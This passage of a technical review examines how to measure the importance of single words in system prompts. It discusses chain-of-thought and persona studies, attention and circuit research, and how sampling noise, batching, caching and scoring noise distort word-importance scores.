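A word can also seem unimportant because the model would have done the same thing without it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, studied this in 29 models with public parameters, six larger ones and Alibaba's commercial Qwen4-Max. They measured the gain from chain-of-thought against two kinds of direct answer. For one, they asked the model for only its final answer. For the other, they wrote the opening of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for reasoning.

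The choice of comparison made a large difference. On competition mathematics problems, with its reasoning mode off, Qwen4-Max gained only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked for the final answer alone, but 16.0 points over the forced ones. Despite being asked for only the answer, it had written a long reply to 79% of the questions, and every long reply in a sample the researchers checked contained a step of reasoning.

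A masking test resembles the first comparison, or an even weaker one. When Ariel and colleagues gave no instruction about showing working, almost every reply to a set of school mathematics problems ran past 16 tokens. Masking "think step by step" in a system prompt would therefore often leave the model reasoning as before, and the words would get a low importance score even if the answer depended on the reasoning.

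Models were also more likely to reason unasked on harder questions, which left the instruction less to add. For each 10-point increase in a question's difficulty, the odds of a long reply rose by 11% on both mathematics sets. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so old findings about "think step by step" may overstate the effect of those words in a system prompt today.

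In 2026 tests on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from chain-of-thought was just 0.7 points. This fits the earlier finding that chain-of-thought does little for questions without mathematics or formal logic.

### Expert roles in system prompts

Many system prompts give the model a role, or persona, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist". The evidence on personas more closely matches the situation of a developer who writes one system prompt for many users.

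In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 questions, with and without expert roles in the system prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers on a five-point scale. The average rating was 4.390 without a role and 4.382 in the best of three conditions with a role, so roles seemed to make almost no difference.

Separating the questions by type gives a different picture:

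| Type of question | Example | Rating without a role | Rating with a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory (850 questions) | Whether three days of chest pain is a reason to worry | 4.376 | 4.403 |
| Conceptual (284 questions) | How higher interest rates bring down inflation | 4.435 | 4.319 |

The role slightly improved the advice and made the explanations worse. Because there were three times as many advisory questions as explanatory ones, the two effects nearly cancelled. The overall rating also combined scores that moved in opposite directions. Roles raised the rating for expert depth from 3.638 to 3.923 but lowered the rating for clarity from 4.896 to 4.550. Whether a developer finds the role helpful could therefore depend on which of the two they measure.

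These differences are small and come from a single model with an AI judge. Also, in the condition shown in the table, a search tool and a second model chose the most suitable of 38 roles for each question. The instruction changed along with the query, so some of the difference between question types may come from the roles themselves.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, used twelve personas and six models. On MMLU, a short expert persona lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0%, and a long one lowered it to 66.3%. On MT-Bench, where open-ended tasks are rated out of ten, personas that matched the task raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered the coding score by 0.65. A safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

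Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with style, format and safety but interfere with recalling facts. The MMLU and safety results support this better than the smaller changes on MT-Bench, where a few replies can shift the average. For example, adding a mathematics persona cut the rating of a model's reply to one question about dice from 9 to 1.5.

They also compared personas in the system prompt with the same personas in the user message. For Llama, which they describe as strongly optimised for system prompts, personas helped more and did less harm in the system prompt. For Qwen and Mixtral, position made little difference. Findings about words in user messages, such as the Wharton results on politeness, may therefore apply to system prompts better for some models than for others.

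*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks, one of the widest ranges of tasks among the persona studies. Expert personas usually helped or had no significant effect. But irrelevant details in a persona sometimes lowered performance by almost 30 percentage points. Making the expert more educated or more specialised often had effects that were negligible or inconsistent across tasks.

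### Effects that hold across models and tasks

Some effects are much more consistent. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role. They tested each task with and without the role on eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program checked whether the replies obeyed explicit rules such as "no commas" or an exact number of sentences. In every model, adding the role lowered the share of replies that obeyed all the rules by 17 to 30 percentage points.

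Adjusting for reply length hardly changed this result, which also did not depend on an AI judge's preferences. The effect did vary with the request. Compliance fell most for rules about the content of a reply and less for rules about its format. Other effects differed between models. The role raised scores for expert depth by nearly 20 points in most of the Qwen models but barely changed those of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

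The gain from chain-of-thought also persists across many changes of wording. Ariel and colleagues measured it with 24 randomly drawn templates, which varied the phrasing of the instructions and the layout but kept the questions the same. Stable differences between models accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in their gains, and the templates accounted for the rest. A model that gained a lot with one template generally gained a lot with the others. These gains are averages over a whole dataset, so they could still differ greatly between questions.

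Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on single words in *Think or Step-by-Step?*. Their ZIP score measures how often a model's answer changes when a word in an instruction is removed or replaced with a related word. They first checked the method on 20 instructions with an obvious key word, such as "Print the digits 123". With GPT-4o mini, the key word scored highest in 18 of them. They then tested seven instructions on four models, with 150 questions from each dataset.

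Nouns made up the largest group of important words in all four models, between 47% and 66%. For GPT-4o mini, the importance of "step-by-step", which the researchers treat as one word, was fairly stable across instructions on mathematics problems but lower on common-sense reasoning tasks. They tried four instructions containing the phrase on each of two sets of mathematics problems, and it ranked first in five of these eight cases and a very close second in two more. On a set of common-sense reasoning tasks, it didn't reach the top three for any of the four instructions, and words such as "think", "problem" and "plan" ranked higher.

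The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, every top-ranked word scored between 26 and 35, whether it was "step-by-step", "answer" or "description". On GSM8K, an easier set of mathematics problems, the top-ranked words scored between 5 and 8. The scores of these words varied far more between datasets than between words. Gohari Sadr and colleagues conclude that instructions have a greater impact on harder tasks.

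Much of the gap may instead come from a difference in the noise floor, the score a word with no effect would get because outputs vary by chance. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5, and models tend to be less consistent on harder questions. If a model gives one answer 83% of the time and a second answer otherwise, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 28% of the time. A word with no effect would then score 28, about the same as "step-by-step" in the simplest instruction on AQUA-RAT.

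Gohari Sadr and colleagues compared each word with repeated runs of the unaltered instruction to decide which words to list, and they list only those whose effect was statistically significant. But they did not subtract the noise from the scores. Rankings within one dataset are therefore safer to use than comparisons between datasets, because the words in a ranking share roughly the same noise floor. Small differences within a ranking still mean little. In one instruction on AQUA-RAT, for example, "plan" scored 28.5 and "step-by-step" scored 28.4.

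## Why the same word acts differently under different queries

Suppose a cooking website gives its assistant the system prompt "Answer briefly, use metric units and round the quantities." The word "metric" may change the answer to one user query a lot and have no effect on the answer to another. At least six things can cause this difference. The cooking examples below are hypothetical.

### Six causes

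Some words apply only to certain topics. "Metric" can change the reply when a user asks how much flour makes twelve pancakes, but not when a user asks why dough rises. "Think step by step" seems to be partly an example of this, since it helps mainly with mathematics and formal logic.

A query may also make the word redundant. If a user writes "Convert this recipe to grams", the reply will use grams whether or not the system prompt contains "metric".

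Sometimes a word changes the reply but not the score, because the score is already at its maximum or minimum. Suppose the scoring function gives 1 to any reply that contains a metric unit. The model writes "1 cup (240 ml)" with "metric" masked and "240 ml" with the word present. Both replies score 1, so the word seems unimportant. Or suppose the function gives 1 only to replies under 20 words, and the user wants a full recipe. "Briefly" might cut the reply from 600 words to 400, but both versions score 0. A finer score, such as the word count, would show the difference.

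Other queries conflict with the word, as when a user who has no kitchen scales asks for cups. "Metric" has no effect if the model always follows the user, but it has some if the model gives both units. A conflict can also make an instruction's effect larger. Ji and colleagues found that giving a model a role made it much less likely to obey explicit rules in the request.

A word may have an effect only in combination with another word. When a user pastes in a recipe that calls for a cup of milk, the full prompt produces "240 ml". With "round" masked, the reply might give 237 ml. With "metric" masked, the reply keeps the cup, so there is no conversion to round. If the recipe was already in round numbers of grams, "round" has no effect. So the importance of "round" depends on the query partly because "metric" changes the reply to some queries and not others.

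The last cause is a near tie between two answers. Suppose a user asks whether butter or oil is better for a sponge cake, and the model recommends each about half the time. Masking "briefly" might move the rate for butter from 48% to 53%, although the word has nothing to do with fat. Similarly, in Mohammadi's flight question, edits as small as replacing a comma could determine whether "only" made the cheaper flight more or less likely. Such an effect is real, because it would persist over any number of runs, but it is weak evidence of how the model interprets the word. If changing a comma in the system prompt moves the rate as much as masking "briefly" does, the near tie is probably the explanation.

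Ceilings and near ties follow from the same arithmetic. A model gives each possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities, so adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Suppose the presence of a word triples the odds of an answer. If the answer has probability $p$ without the word, its probability with the word is

$$p' = \frac{3p}{1+2p}$$

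If a word triples the odds of an output, it raises a probability of 50% to 75%, but 90% only to 96%, and 99% to 99.7%. The word has the same influence inside the model each time, yet it changes the probability by 25 percentage points on one query and less than 1 point on another.

### How a transformer reads the system prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Most layers contain several attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers: a key, a value and a query vector (which has nothing to do with the user query). It compares the query vector of the current token with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

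$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $a_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, $q_t$ is the query vector of token $t$, $k_s$ is the key vector of token $s$, and $d$ is the dimension of these vectors. The head then outputs the sum of the tokens' values, weighted by $a_{ts}$.

The sum covers only positions up to $t$, so a token can draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. This is called causal attention. Since the system prompt comes first, nothing the user writes can change its keys and values. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the internal states of earlier tokens stay the same in every layer when new tokens arrive.

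Because a system prompt's keys and values don't depend on the user's query, providers can save money by caching them and reusing them for many users. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes how a developer can load a system prompt into the cache before any user has written anything, with a placeholder such as "warmup" as the user message. According to Anthropic, caching has no effect on the reply. That could not be true if the cached keys and values depended on the query.

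Masking is different because it changes the system prompt itself. vLLM, open-source software for running models, identifies each stored block by its own tokens and all the tokens before it (vLLM, *Automatic Prefix Caching*). If "metric" is masked, vLLM therefore can't reuse the stored block that contains it or any later block. Masking "metric" can also change what the model stores for "round".

Some newer models, including Kimi K3, also contain linear attention layers, which compress all the text processed so far into one running state. *WavePP* (2026) notes that software cannot rewind this state to an earlier position, so it has to save copies along the way. A copy saved at the end of the system prompt still can't depend on the query, because the model hasn't processed the query yet.

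For a given system prompt, masking a word changes the stored material in the same way for every query. The word's effect varies only once the tokens of the query and the reply attend to that material. Suppose a head at the end of the user's message divides its attention among "metric", "briefly" and one word of the query. For the pancake question, their match scores (the exponents in the formula) are 2, 0 and 1, so "metric" gets a weight of 0.67. For the question about dough, the scores are 0, 0 and 3, and the weight of "metric" falls to 0.05. A long query can also lower the weight of "metric" without changing its match score, because the attention is divided among more tokens.

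### Does changed attention explain changed importance?

Hackmann and colleagues argue that a word's importance score varies because the user's input changes the model's attention to that word. Under the mechanism above, attention to the system prompt does depend on the query, but this does not prove that the change in attention causes the change in score.

An attention weight shows what share of one head's mixture comes from one token. It doesn't show what information that token's value contains or whether later layers use it. The information may also have moved to another token. If the stored state of "round" already reflects that "metric" came before it, the model can reply in metric units while giving "metric" almost no weight. A word's importance can also change even if its influence inside the model does not, as in the tripled-odds example.

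In 2019, researchers disputed whether attention explains a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with an attention layer on top. They compared each word's attention weight with how much the output changed when they removed that word, which is close to what masking measures. The average rank correlation, where 1 would mean the same order, ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 depending on the dataset. It was much higher in simpler models that processed each word separately. This fits the idea that attention becomes a poor guide to a word's importance once information has spread between words.

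In a second, more controversial experiment, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could produce the same prediction. In one negative film review, the model gave most weight to "waste", but moving the weight to "was" left the prediction unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but rejected this second argument. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text after training, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's. They then used attention weights to guide a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal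 weights and 0.700 with the deliberately different ones. The original weights therefore carried useful information. In their view, attention offers one possible explanation of a prediction, and finding other explanations does not refute it.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different attention weights when the task was question answering or judging whether one sentence implies another. The freedom to vary attention weights that researchers found in 2019 may therefore have come partly from the simple two-way classification tasks they used.

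Both sides accepted that attention was only weakly related to the effect of removing a word, which is the result that matters most for word importance. The networks tested were not transformers, so the exact correlations may not carry over, but attributing a change in importance to attention still requires measuring both. Hackmann and colleagues did not measure both, although their introduction cites Jain and Wallace as a reason to be cautious about attention.

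### Circuits for single queries

More recent research tries to trace what attention passes on by looking for circuits, which are small parts of a model's internal network that produce particular behaviours. Most studies average over many inputs to find one circuit per task, but some now trace a separate circuit for each input.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) gave small models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should continue with "Mary". They varied the order of the names and the wording. The circuits in GPT-2 Small fell into two groups according to the order of the names, while those in Pythia-160M grouped mainly by wording.

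One attention head in GPT-2 helped move the right name to the output in both groups, but it used different signals to find the name. When the right name was the second of the two at the start, the head relied on a signal that roughly meant "second item in a pair". When it was the first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Two inputs can therefore lead the same head to attend to the right word for different reasons, and attention weights alone would not show this. A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.

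*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question. For each question, Wu and Barez wrote nine paraphrases, derived a circuit from each version, and kept the one that best reproduced the model's behaviour on the original. With a small Llama model and questions from MMLU, circuits containing 1.3% of the model's connections recovered about 60% of its behaviour on average. Averaging over the paraphrases worked no better than using the original question alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may give too little weight to connections that matter only for the original question.

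Some differences between circuits, though, come from noise in the search method rather than from how the model works. In one example, Wu and Barez compared circuits of 500 connections for a single question, its paraphrases and the task as a whole, and only 66 connections appeared in all of them. Slightly different scores can lead the method to select different connections.

Whether a model seems to use the same circuit for every query depends heavily on the size of the components examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for 1,000 examples of each of six tasks in five models. For large components such as attention heads, a median of 89% of an example's circuit consisted of components that recurred in at least half the examples of the task. For individual neurons, the median was only 4%. The method of finding circuits also matters, since two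 methods applied to the same task produced less similar circuits than one method applied to two different tasks.

The signals that pass between a model's components can differ across inputs, even though the weights are fixed and many large components recur. This helps to explain the contrary view in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) that circuits are stable structures in the weights, not built anew for each input. None of these four studies masks a word in a system prompt and tracks its effect under different user queries, so they make query dependence plausible but don't measure it.

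### What system prompts change inside a model

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, ran 100 general queries through 17 models with and without each of 20 system prompts, and compared the internal representations layer by layer. Their measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment, is 1 if the tokens' representations have the same geometric structure in both cases. They averaged it over the 100 queries and counted a layer as changed if the average was below 0.95. The table gives the results for the 14 smaller models.

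| Type of system prompt | Example | Average share of layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety." (first sentence) | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

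The changed layers affect the output. Usama and Chang replaced the internal states of either the most changed or the least changed layers with those from a run without the system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the most changed layers altered the replies to coding queries more.

These results show that the effect depends on the type of instruction. They provide little evidence about whether it also depends on the query, because the main figures are averages over all 100 queries. For six models, Usama and Chang do report a spread across "query subsets", such as 81.5% plus or minus 9 points for persona prompts in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But they don't explain how they formed the subsets, and averages over groups of queries vary less than single queries do. The coding test shows the spread across ten individual queries, but all ten explicitly ask for Python code, so they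 exclude most of the variety a developer would care about.

The low figure for safety prompts may partly reflect the choice of queries. Usama and Chang note that such prompts only require a model to refuse a narrow class of requests, while their queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. If a safety prompt lowered the similarity in some layer to 0.5 for five relevant queries and left it at 0.99 for the other 95, the average would be 0.966, and the layer would count as unchanged. The prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." affected the layers in almost the same pattern as the restrictive prompts. Usama and Chang take this as evidence that both kinds of prompt engage the same pathways, but it could also happen if neither kind was relevant to most of the queries.

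### Choosing queries for a test

A tester can avoid this problem by including queries for each cause that could plausibly affect the word. It helps to keep the topic the same and change one thing at a time, so that a difference in the effect has fewer possible explanations. For "metric" in the cooking prompt, the set might include these:

| User query | Expected effect of "metric" | What a different result could mean |
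|---|---|---|
| How much flour do I need for twelve pancakes? | Large | The model uses metric units anyway, or the score is too coarse |
| The same question, "in grams" | Almost none | The word affects more than the choice of units |
| The same question, "in cups" | Depends on the model | The result shows how far the model follows the user |
| Why does dough rise? | Almost none | The word has a side effect, so the replies are worth reading |
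| Butter or oil in a sponge cake? (scored by the recommendation) | Small, in either direction | A large effect suggests a real link between "metric" and the choice |

Writing down the expected effects before the test makes it harder to invent an explanation for a chance result. The tester should also look at the scores with the word masked. If nearly all of them are at the maximum, a finer scoring function may help more than additional queries. To find out whether "metric" and "round" depend on each other, the tester needs to mask them together as well as separately.

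Such a set shows where a word's effect varies. To estimate the average effect, the tester still has to weight the queries by how common they are among users.

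## Why scores change when the same measurement is repeated

If a developer measures the importance of "concisely" twice with the same system prompt, query and settings, the two scores will usually differ. This run-to-run noise arises because models sample their tokens at random, servers round numbers differently from one request to the next, and some scoring functions give the same reply different scores. Methods that test random combinations of words add further noise.

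### Random sampling of tokens

At any temperature above 0, an early random choice can affect everything that follows. If a reply happens to begin with "There are several ways" rather than "The easiest way", the model may write a long list instead of a single suggestion.

In *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) had GPT-4o summarise the same customer reviews ten times at each of four temperatures and measured how similar the summaries were in meaning. The average similarity, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.98 at temperature 0 to 0.96 at 0.1, 0.85 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1, the temperature that Hackmann and colleagues used.

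Some systems let the user set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes that a seed controls only sampling, not numerical differences between servers. Setting a seed also doesn't make a score more accurate, because a tester who always uses the same seed gets the same draws each time, including any unusual ones.

### Differences that remain at temperature 0

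Setting the temperature to 0 removes random sampling, but replies can still differ. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which a large Qwen model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

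The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines found that the order varies because a server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Many engineers had assumed that the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times. The same batch gives the same result every time, but its size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. When the researchers used software that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Even an improved version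 of this software was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test workload that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes variation at temperature 0 in SGLang, another program for running models, to changing batches, along with the reuse of stored calculations.

Such tiny differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two runs of the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model chose a different word and the rest of the reply changed.

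*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found that a small Qwen model sometimes chose a different token when it processed the same text in a batch of 32 instead of alone. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two tokens were closest. No token changed when the model used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, but 32-bit numbers roughly double the memory and computation required. Training models to separate their top two tokens more clearly reduced the share of changed replies from 53.8% to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

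In one of their tests, batching had no effect on texts of 512 tokens, but on texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the top two tokens at more than half of the steps. A developer who tried only the longer text would wrongly conclude that the model was deterministic.

Prompt caching, which reuses stored calculations for a shared system prompt, creates a more specific problem for masking. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that turning caching on changed the text of 30% to 52% of replies at temperature 0, depending on the model. Fewer than 1% changed when Verma repeated a test with identical software settings.

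A masked prompt can't reuse what the server has stored from the masked word onwards, so caching alone may make its replies differ from the baseline, and more runs won't remove the difference. The safest course is to switch caching off for the whole test. Verma tested only open models, so commercial services may behave differently. Despite the changes in wording, average accuracy on mathematics problems changed by less than 1 percentage point in Verma's tests, so a score for correct answers would change less than one for exact wording.

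Even if scores repeat perfectly at temperature 0, they measure a word's effect on only one reply. That effect may differ from the word's average effect on the replies users receive from a product that runs at temperature 1. Messing notes that always choosing the most likely token hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

### Noise in the scoring function

Unlike a word count, an AI judge may give the same text different scores when it repeats a rating. Ye and Yoganarasimhan generated three summaries for each set of reviews and had GPT-4o rate each summary three times, from 0 to 10, for how well it covered the relevant information. They attribute 53% of the variance in the ratings to differences between the summaries and 47% to the judge giving the same summary different ratings.

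This probably understates the judge's share. The average of three ratings still contains a third of the judge's noise variance, and this calculation counts that third as a difference between summaries. After correcting for this, the judge's share is about 56%.

Rating each reply several times reduces only the judge's noise. On the published figures, four ratings of a single summary would cut the total variance by about 35%, and no number of ratings could cut it by more than 47%. Reducing the rest requires generating new replies. Ye and Yoganarasimhan report a much larger drop. When they went from one rating to four, the variance of their final values fell from about 0.25 to 0.05. This suggests that they reused the same summaries throughout, so the variation between summaries wasn't measured.

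Changing the judge can matter even more. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. If one judge scores every reply in a masking test, its general strictness cancels out when the tester compares the masked and unmasked replies, but not if the provider updates the judge halfway through or a second team repeats the test with a different judge.

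### Shapley values and random combinations of words

Leave-one-out masks one word at a time, so every repetition tests the same versions of the prompt. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a word's contribution averaged over all combinations of the other words present or absent. It works better when words overlap or depend on each other, but each added word doubles the number of combinations. The seven words of "Answer concisely and always suggest using Python" have 128 combinations, and a 20-word prompt has over a million. Testers therefore often use a random sample of combinations, and each new sample gives slightly different values.

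For example, suppose that in the cooking prompt, "round" raises the score by 1 when "metric" is also present and otherwise has no effect. Its Shapley value is 0.5, because "metric" is present in half of the cases, weighted as the method requires. A random sample of ten cases might include "metric" three times or seven times, giving an estimate of 0.3 or 0.7, even if the model always gave the same reply to the same prompt. With ten cases, the typical error is 0.16, and halving it takes four times as many cases. Ye and Yoganarasimhan note that no unbiased method does fundamentally better without extra assumptions about how the parts interact.

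Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine what happens when the replies vary too. Shapley values normally add up to a known total, which is the score of the full prompt minus the score of an empty one. Take a prompt with only two words, "concisely" and "Python", and suppose the replies have these lengths:

| Words present | Length of reply |
|---|---|
| Neither | 200 |
| Only "concisely" | 120 |
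| Only "Python" | 190 |
| Both | 110 |

With two words, the Shapley value of each is the average of its effect on its own and its effect when the other is present:

$$\phi_{\text{concisely}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(120-200)+(110-190)\bigr] = -80$$

$$\phi_{\text{Python}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(190-200)+(110-120)\bigr] = -10$$

The sum is −90, which equals 110 − 200, because 120 and 190 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel.

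If the tester generates a new reply every time the calculation needs one, the reply lengths for prompts with only one of the words may no longer cancel when the two words' values are added. For example, if the prompt with only "concisely" produces 120 words the first time and 150 the second, the value of "Python" becomes −25, and the two values add up to −105 instead of −90.

Naudot and colleagues restore the rule by caching, which means saving the result for each combination and reusing it wherever the calculation needs it. For seven words, this also reduces the number of results needed from 896 to 128. But if the saved reply is the one with 150 words, "concisely" gets −65 and "Python" gets −25. These values add up to −90, as they should, but each is off by 15. Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching can make a model seem less random than it is. Saving the average of several replies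 for each combination would reduce the errors and keep the total correct.

Shapley values should also give zero to any word that has no effect. Naudot and colleagues prove this for all the methods they study, provided that the observed scores with and without the word are equal in every combination. The condition fails if, by chance, one reply has 66 words and the other has 70. Caching doesn't help, because the versions with and without the word are separate cache entries, each with its own random reply.

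Testing every combination of words removes the error from sampling combinations, but the replies still vary randomly, and the resulting error can be considerable. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 40 words, and the tester saves one reply for each of the 128 combinations of a seven-word prompt, the Shapley value of a word with no effect will have a standard deviation of about 13 words. Leave-one-out with the same number of replies, 16 for each of eight versions of the prompt, would do about as well, with a standard deviation of 14 words.

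### The noise floor

Shapley values average signed differences, so chance errors cancel out over many repetitions. Hackmann and colleagues' scores have a noise floor because their formula uses absolute differences, which prevents the errors from canceling.

Let $X$ be the score of a reply to the original prompt and $Y$ the score of a reply with the word masked. If the word has no effect, $X$ and $Y$ have the same mean. Assume $X$ and $Y$ are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation $s$.

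1. The difference $X - Y$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of $s^2 + s^2 = 2s^2$, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,s$.
2. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$ has an average absolute value of $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$.
3. Putting $\sqrt{2}\,s$ in place of $\sigma$ gives the noise floor:

$$E|X-Y| = \sqrt{2}\,s \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

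If reply lengths have a standard deviation $s$ of 40 words, a word that has no effect scores about 45. Comparing each masked reply with the average of three baseline replies lowers that score to about $0.92s$, or 37 words. Even if the tester knew the true baseline average, the score would be about $0.80s$, or 32 words, because the masked replies would still vary.

Adding more runs to the formula doesn't lower the floor. The average of many absolute differences simply gets closer to 45. What helps is to average the scores for each version of the prompt first and then take the difference. With $N$ runs per version, each average has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{N}$, so the floor falls to

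$$E|\bar{X}-\bar{Y}| = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi N}}$$

The table shows the score that a useless word can expect under the two methods when $s$ is 40 words.

| Runs per version | Average of the absolute differences | Absolute difference of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 45 | 26 |
| 10 | 45 | 14 |
| 25 | 45 | 9 |
| 100 | 45 | 5 |

If the tester also keeps the sign of the difference, the expected score of a useless word is 0 for any number of runs, although a single estimate can still differ noticeably from 0.

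The score also changes a lot between repetitions when there are only three runs, as in Hackmann and colleagues' experiments. The average of three absolute differences has a standard deviation of about 20 words around the floor of 45, so a useless word might score 30 in one test and 60 in the next.

Subtracting the floor from a score doesn't recover the true effect, because noise adds less to the score when the effect is larger. In the same example, a word that shortens replies by 40 words on average has an expected score of 56, only 11 more than a useless word. A word that shortens them by 100 has an expected score of 102, which is close to its true effect.

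Noise can even reverse a ranking. Suppose we count a reply as 1 if it mentions Python and 0 if it doesn't, and the chance of a mention is $p$. Two replies to the same prompt then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is the noise floor for this kind of score. In the invented example about birthday presents, 30% of replies mention Python with the full prompt and none do when "Python" is masked, so the expected score of "Python" is 0.30. But masking a useless word such as "and" leaves the rate at 30%, so its expected score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The useless word ranks above the word that causes every mention of Python, and more runs would only make this wrong ranking look more certain. Averaging the replies to each prompt before comparing them gives the right scores, 0.30 for "Python" and close to 0 for "and".

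### How noise imitates query dependence

The noise floor is proportional to $s$, and some queries produce much more variable replies than others. The standard deviation might be 10 words for replies to "What is the capital of Peru?" and 120 words for replies to "Plan a week in Peru". A word with no effect would then score about 11 on the first query and 135 on the second. A developer who saw these scores might conclude that the word matters twelve times as much for travel plans as for simple facts.

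A pattern that appears in every repetition does not prove query dependence, because the difference in noise between the two queries is stable and would produce the same pattern each time. Taking the difference of averages over 25 runs would lower the two scores to about 2 and 27. The false pattern would be smaller in absolute terms, but the second score would still be twelve times the first.

Real models show differences of this size even at temperature 0. Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and measured how much the length of its answer to each question varied. The last column shows the noise floor calculated from their results using the formula.

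| Questions | Average standard deviation | Approximate noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| Easy coding problems | 8 tokens | 9 tokens |
| General mathematics (MATH500) | 53 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 211 tokens | 239 tokens |

A useless word could seem far more important for competition mathematics than for easy coding. For a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, the standard deviation of response length on the competition problems was over 9,000 tokens. A test on a single, stable server would probably vary less, and the lengths may not be normally distributed. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero for both models on those problems.

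Judges' ratings have the same problem. In Messing's safety benchmark, the variance between repeated ratings was 0.001 for questions seeking specialised advice and 0.033 for questions about sex crimes. The standard deviation, and therefore the noise floor, was nearly six times as high for the questions about sex crimes.

A shared baseline can create another false pattern. To save money, testers usually generate one set of baseline replies for each query and compare every masked version with it. Suppose replies to a query have an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 40, but the three baseline replies average 246. Every masked version will then seem to shorten the replies by about 46 words, whichever word is missing. Under the absolute-difference formula, each useless word would score about 51 on this query, compared with 32 on a query where the baseline average was exactly 200,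 so the whole prompt would seem to matter more for the first query.

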